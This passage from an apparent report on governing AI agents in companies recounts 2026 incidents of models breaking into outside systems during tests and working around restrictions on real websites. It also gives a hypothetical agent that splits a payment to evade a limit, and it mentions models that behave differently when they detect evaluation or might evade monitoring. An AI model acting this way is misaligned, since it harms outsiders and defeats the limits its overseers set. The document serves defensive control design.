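The argument that agents have made loss of control an ordinary company risk draws on several incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

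Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

These incidents are only a rough guide to what a business should expect, because the models were doing cybersecurity exercises. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices has not asked it to attack anything. Another Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers cases closer to ordinary work. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

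A deployer's agent could do the same on a small scale. If the accounting system rejects a £5,000 payment because it exceeds a limit, an agent trying to finish its task might split the payment into several smaller ones. The company would then have lost control of some of its money, but staff could still cut off the agent's access. Loss of control in the sense used in frontier safety would mean that staff could no longer reliably stop the agent.

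Agents have therefore made unauthorised AI actions an ordinary company risk. The incidents also show that such actions can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part in a test. They are weaker evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe by defeating every attempt to stop it. But anyone preparing for that catastrophe can learn from smaller failures, because the first steps may be the same.

### Treating a model like an insider

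Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct addresses agents that work around restrictions. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than break the rules. An agent that followed this code would report the rejected £5,000 payment and leave it unpaid. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the code is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

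The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related argument in October. He thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He also thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

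The comparison with employees is useful because companies already know how to limit the damage an employee can do. They restrict access, separate duties and keep records. A company can prevent one person from both setting up a supplier and paying it without first deciding whether that person is dishonest.

Comparing agents to employees also has limits. An employee who steals may lose their job or go to prison, but neither threat applies to an agent. Employees at different companies mostly make separate mistakes, while agents at thousands of companies may run on the same model and share its weaknesses. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents, so it benefits if companies see agents as insiders to monitor. Its advice may still be right, but a company should check whether it needs the product.

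### What is known about deployers' controls

There is little evidence on how well ordinary companies control their AI agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that companies are adopting responsible-AI policies, but that this work lags behind AI deployment. It also finds uncertainty about whether developers or their customers should be accountable.

In a spring 2024 survey for *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 61% of respondents cited a lack of tangible metrics as a problem in reporting on AI governance, and 44% cited the absence of a clear mandate. These problems might make agents difficult for compliance teams. For example, a compliance officer without a clear mandate may hesitate to switch off an agent that the sales department depends on. But the survey was conducted before most companies had agents that could do much by themselves.

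Figures from vendors need particular care. Microsoft reports that more than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on threats to AI agents, which shows substantial interest but not whether the agents they build are safer. Surveys in which companies report whether they "govern" their agents have a similar weakness, because a company with only a one-page policy might answer yes.

In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advises companies to act on AI safety without waiting for regulators. She recommends that they build safety into how they classify AI risks and ask suppliers for independent assessments before buying. She also suggests asking whether a task needs a frontier model at all. A simpler program might be enough to pay routine invoices, for example.

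### Reviewing an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler decides it needs an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. It runs on a frontier developer's model, which the wholesaler cannot inspect or retrain.

The review begins with permissions. The agent should have its own account, so that nobody confuses its actions with an employee's. It can pay approved suppliers, but it cannot add a supplier, change bank details or raise its own limits. These restrictions protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A fraudulent invoice might contain text telling the agent to send the money to a new account, but the payment system would block the transfer even if the agent tried to make it.

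A spending limit also caps the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. If an agent makes ten payments a minute, averaging £500 each, and a fault makes all of them wrong, the company loses £5,000 a minute, or £150,000 if staff take half an hour to notice. If a person has to approve anything beyond the first £20,000 each day, the agent stops after 40 payments, or four minutes. The limit has to apply to the total, because a limit on each payment would not catch an agent that splits large payments into small ones. It also has to operate in the payment system, where the agent cannot change it.

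The company then decides which payments need a person's approval. Google's agent for the Chrome browser always asks for confirmation before it pays. A separate AI model also checks the agent's proposed actions and can veto any that don't match what the user wanted. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, asks before it sends or changes content unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. That exception would be risky for payments, since "pay everything due this week" could count as permission to pay a false invoice.

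Asking for approval every time creates a different problem. A clerk who had to approve 1,200 payments in an eight-hour day would have 24 seconds for each, with no breaks, and would probably start approving them without looking. It would be better to ask for approval only when a payment is large, unusual or the first to a supplier, and to check a random sample of the rest.

The agent also needs a named owner. The head of accounts is a better choice than the IT manager, because the owner has to recognize a suspicious payment. The owner sets the agent's limits and reviews them when the developer releases a new version of the model. Another person should check the owner's decisions.

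Logs should record what the agent read, what it tried to do, who approved it and what the bank did. The agent must not be able to edit them, and someone should regularly compare them with the bank's statements, because a log can be incomplete. Microsoft describes a flaw that could have let attackers use its Copilot assistant to open files without the main audit log recording it. A second logging system did record this activity, and investigators searched more than 90 million entries and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

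Finally, the company has to decide who can stop the agent. Any clerk on duty should be able to do it without asking a manager, but only the owner should be able to restart it. To stop the agent, the clerk should revoke its access to the bank, because a typed instruction works only if the agent follows it. Staff also need to know how to recall payments already in progress, and should practise the whole procedure.

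### What only the developer can answer

Several of these steps also help against loss of control of a frontier model. Narrow permissions, limits enforced outside the model, separate logs and a practised shutdown don't depend on trusting the model.

A frontier developer also has to plan for a model that looks for ways around these controls. If the model might break into other systems or copy itself onto them, the developer cannot limit the total damage the way the wholesaler can with money.

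The wholesaler can check its own controls but needs the developer's help with questions about the model.

| Part of the review | What the wholesaler can check | What it has to ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which accounts and suppliers the agent can reach | How often the model works around restrictions |
| Named owner | Who is responsible for the payments | Who will respond if the model causes an incident |
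| Logs | Whether the records match the bank's statements | Whether the model can evade monitoring |
| Authority to stop | Whether revoking access stops the payments | Whether the model resisted shutdown in tests |
| New versions | Whether the agent still handles old invoices correctly | What changed in training, and which tests the developer repeated |

The wholesaler could try to answer some of these questions by running the agent on fake invoices, but the agent may behave differently with real money. Microsoft describes research in which reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, and complied more often with harmful requests if the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical or free of consequences. A small company has little chance of finding out why behaviour differs, while the developer can examine the model's training and internal workings and compare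 reports from many customers.

Even the developer may not be able to predict what happens when agents interact. For example, the wholesaler's suppliers might use agents to issue invoices and chase late payments. Researchers at Google have studied a possible future in which a network of agents can do things that no single agent could. They recommend safeguards for the whole network, including circuit breakers that halt activity when something goes wrong. Neither the wholesaler nor its developer could install these safeguards alone.
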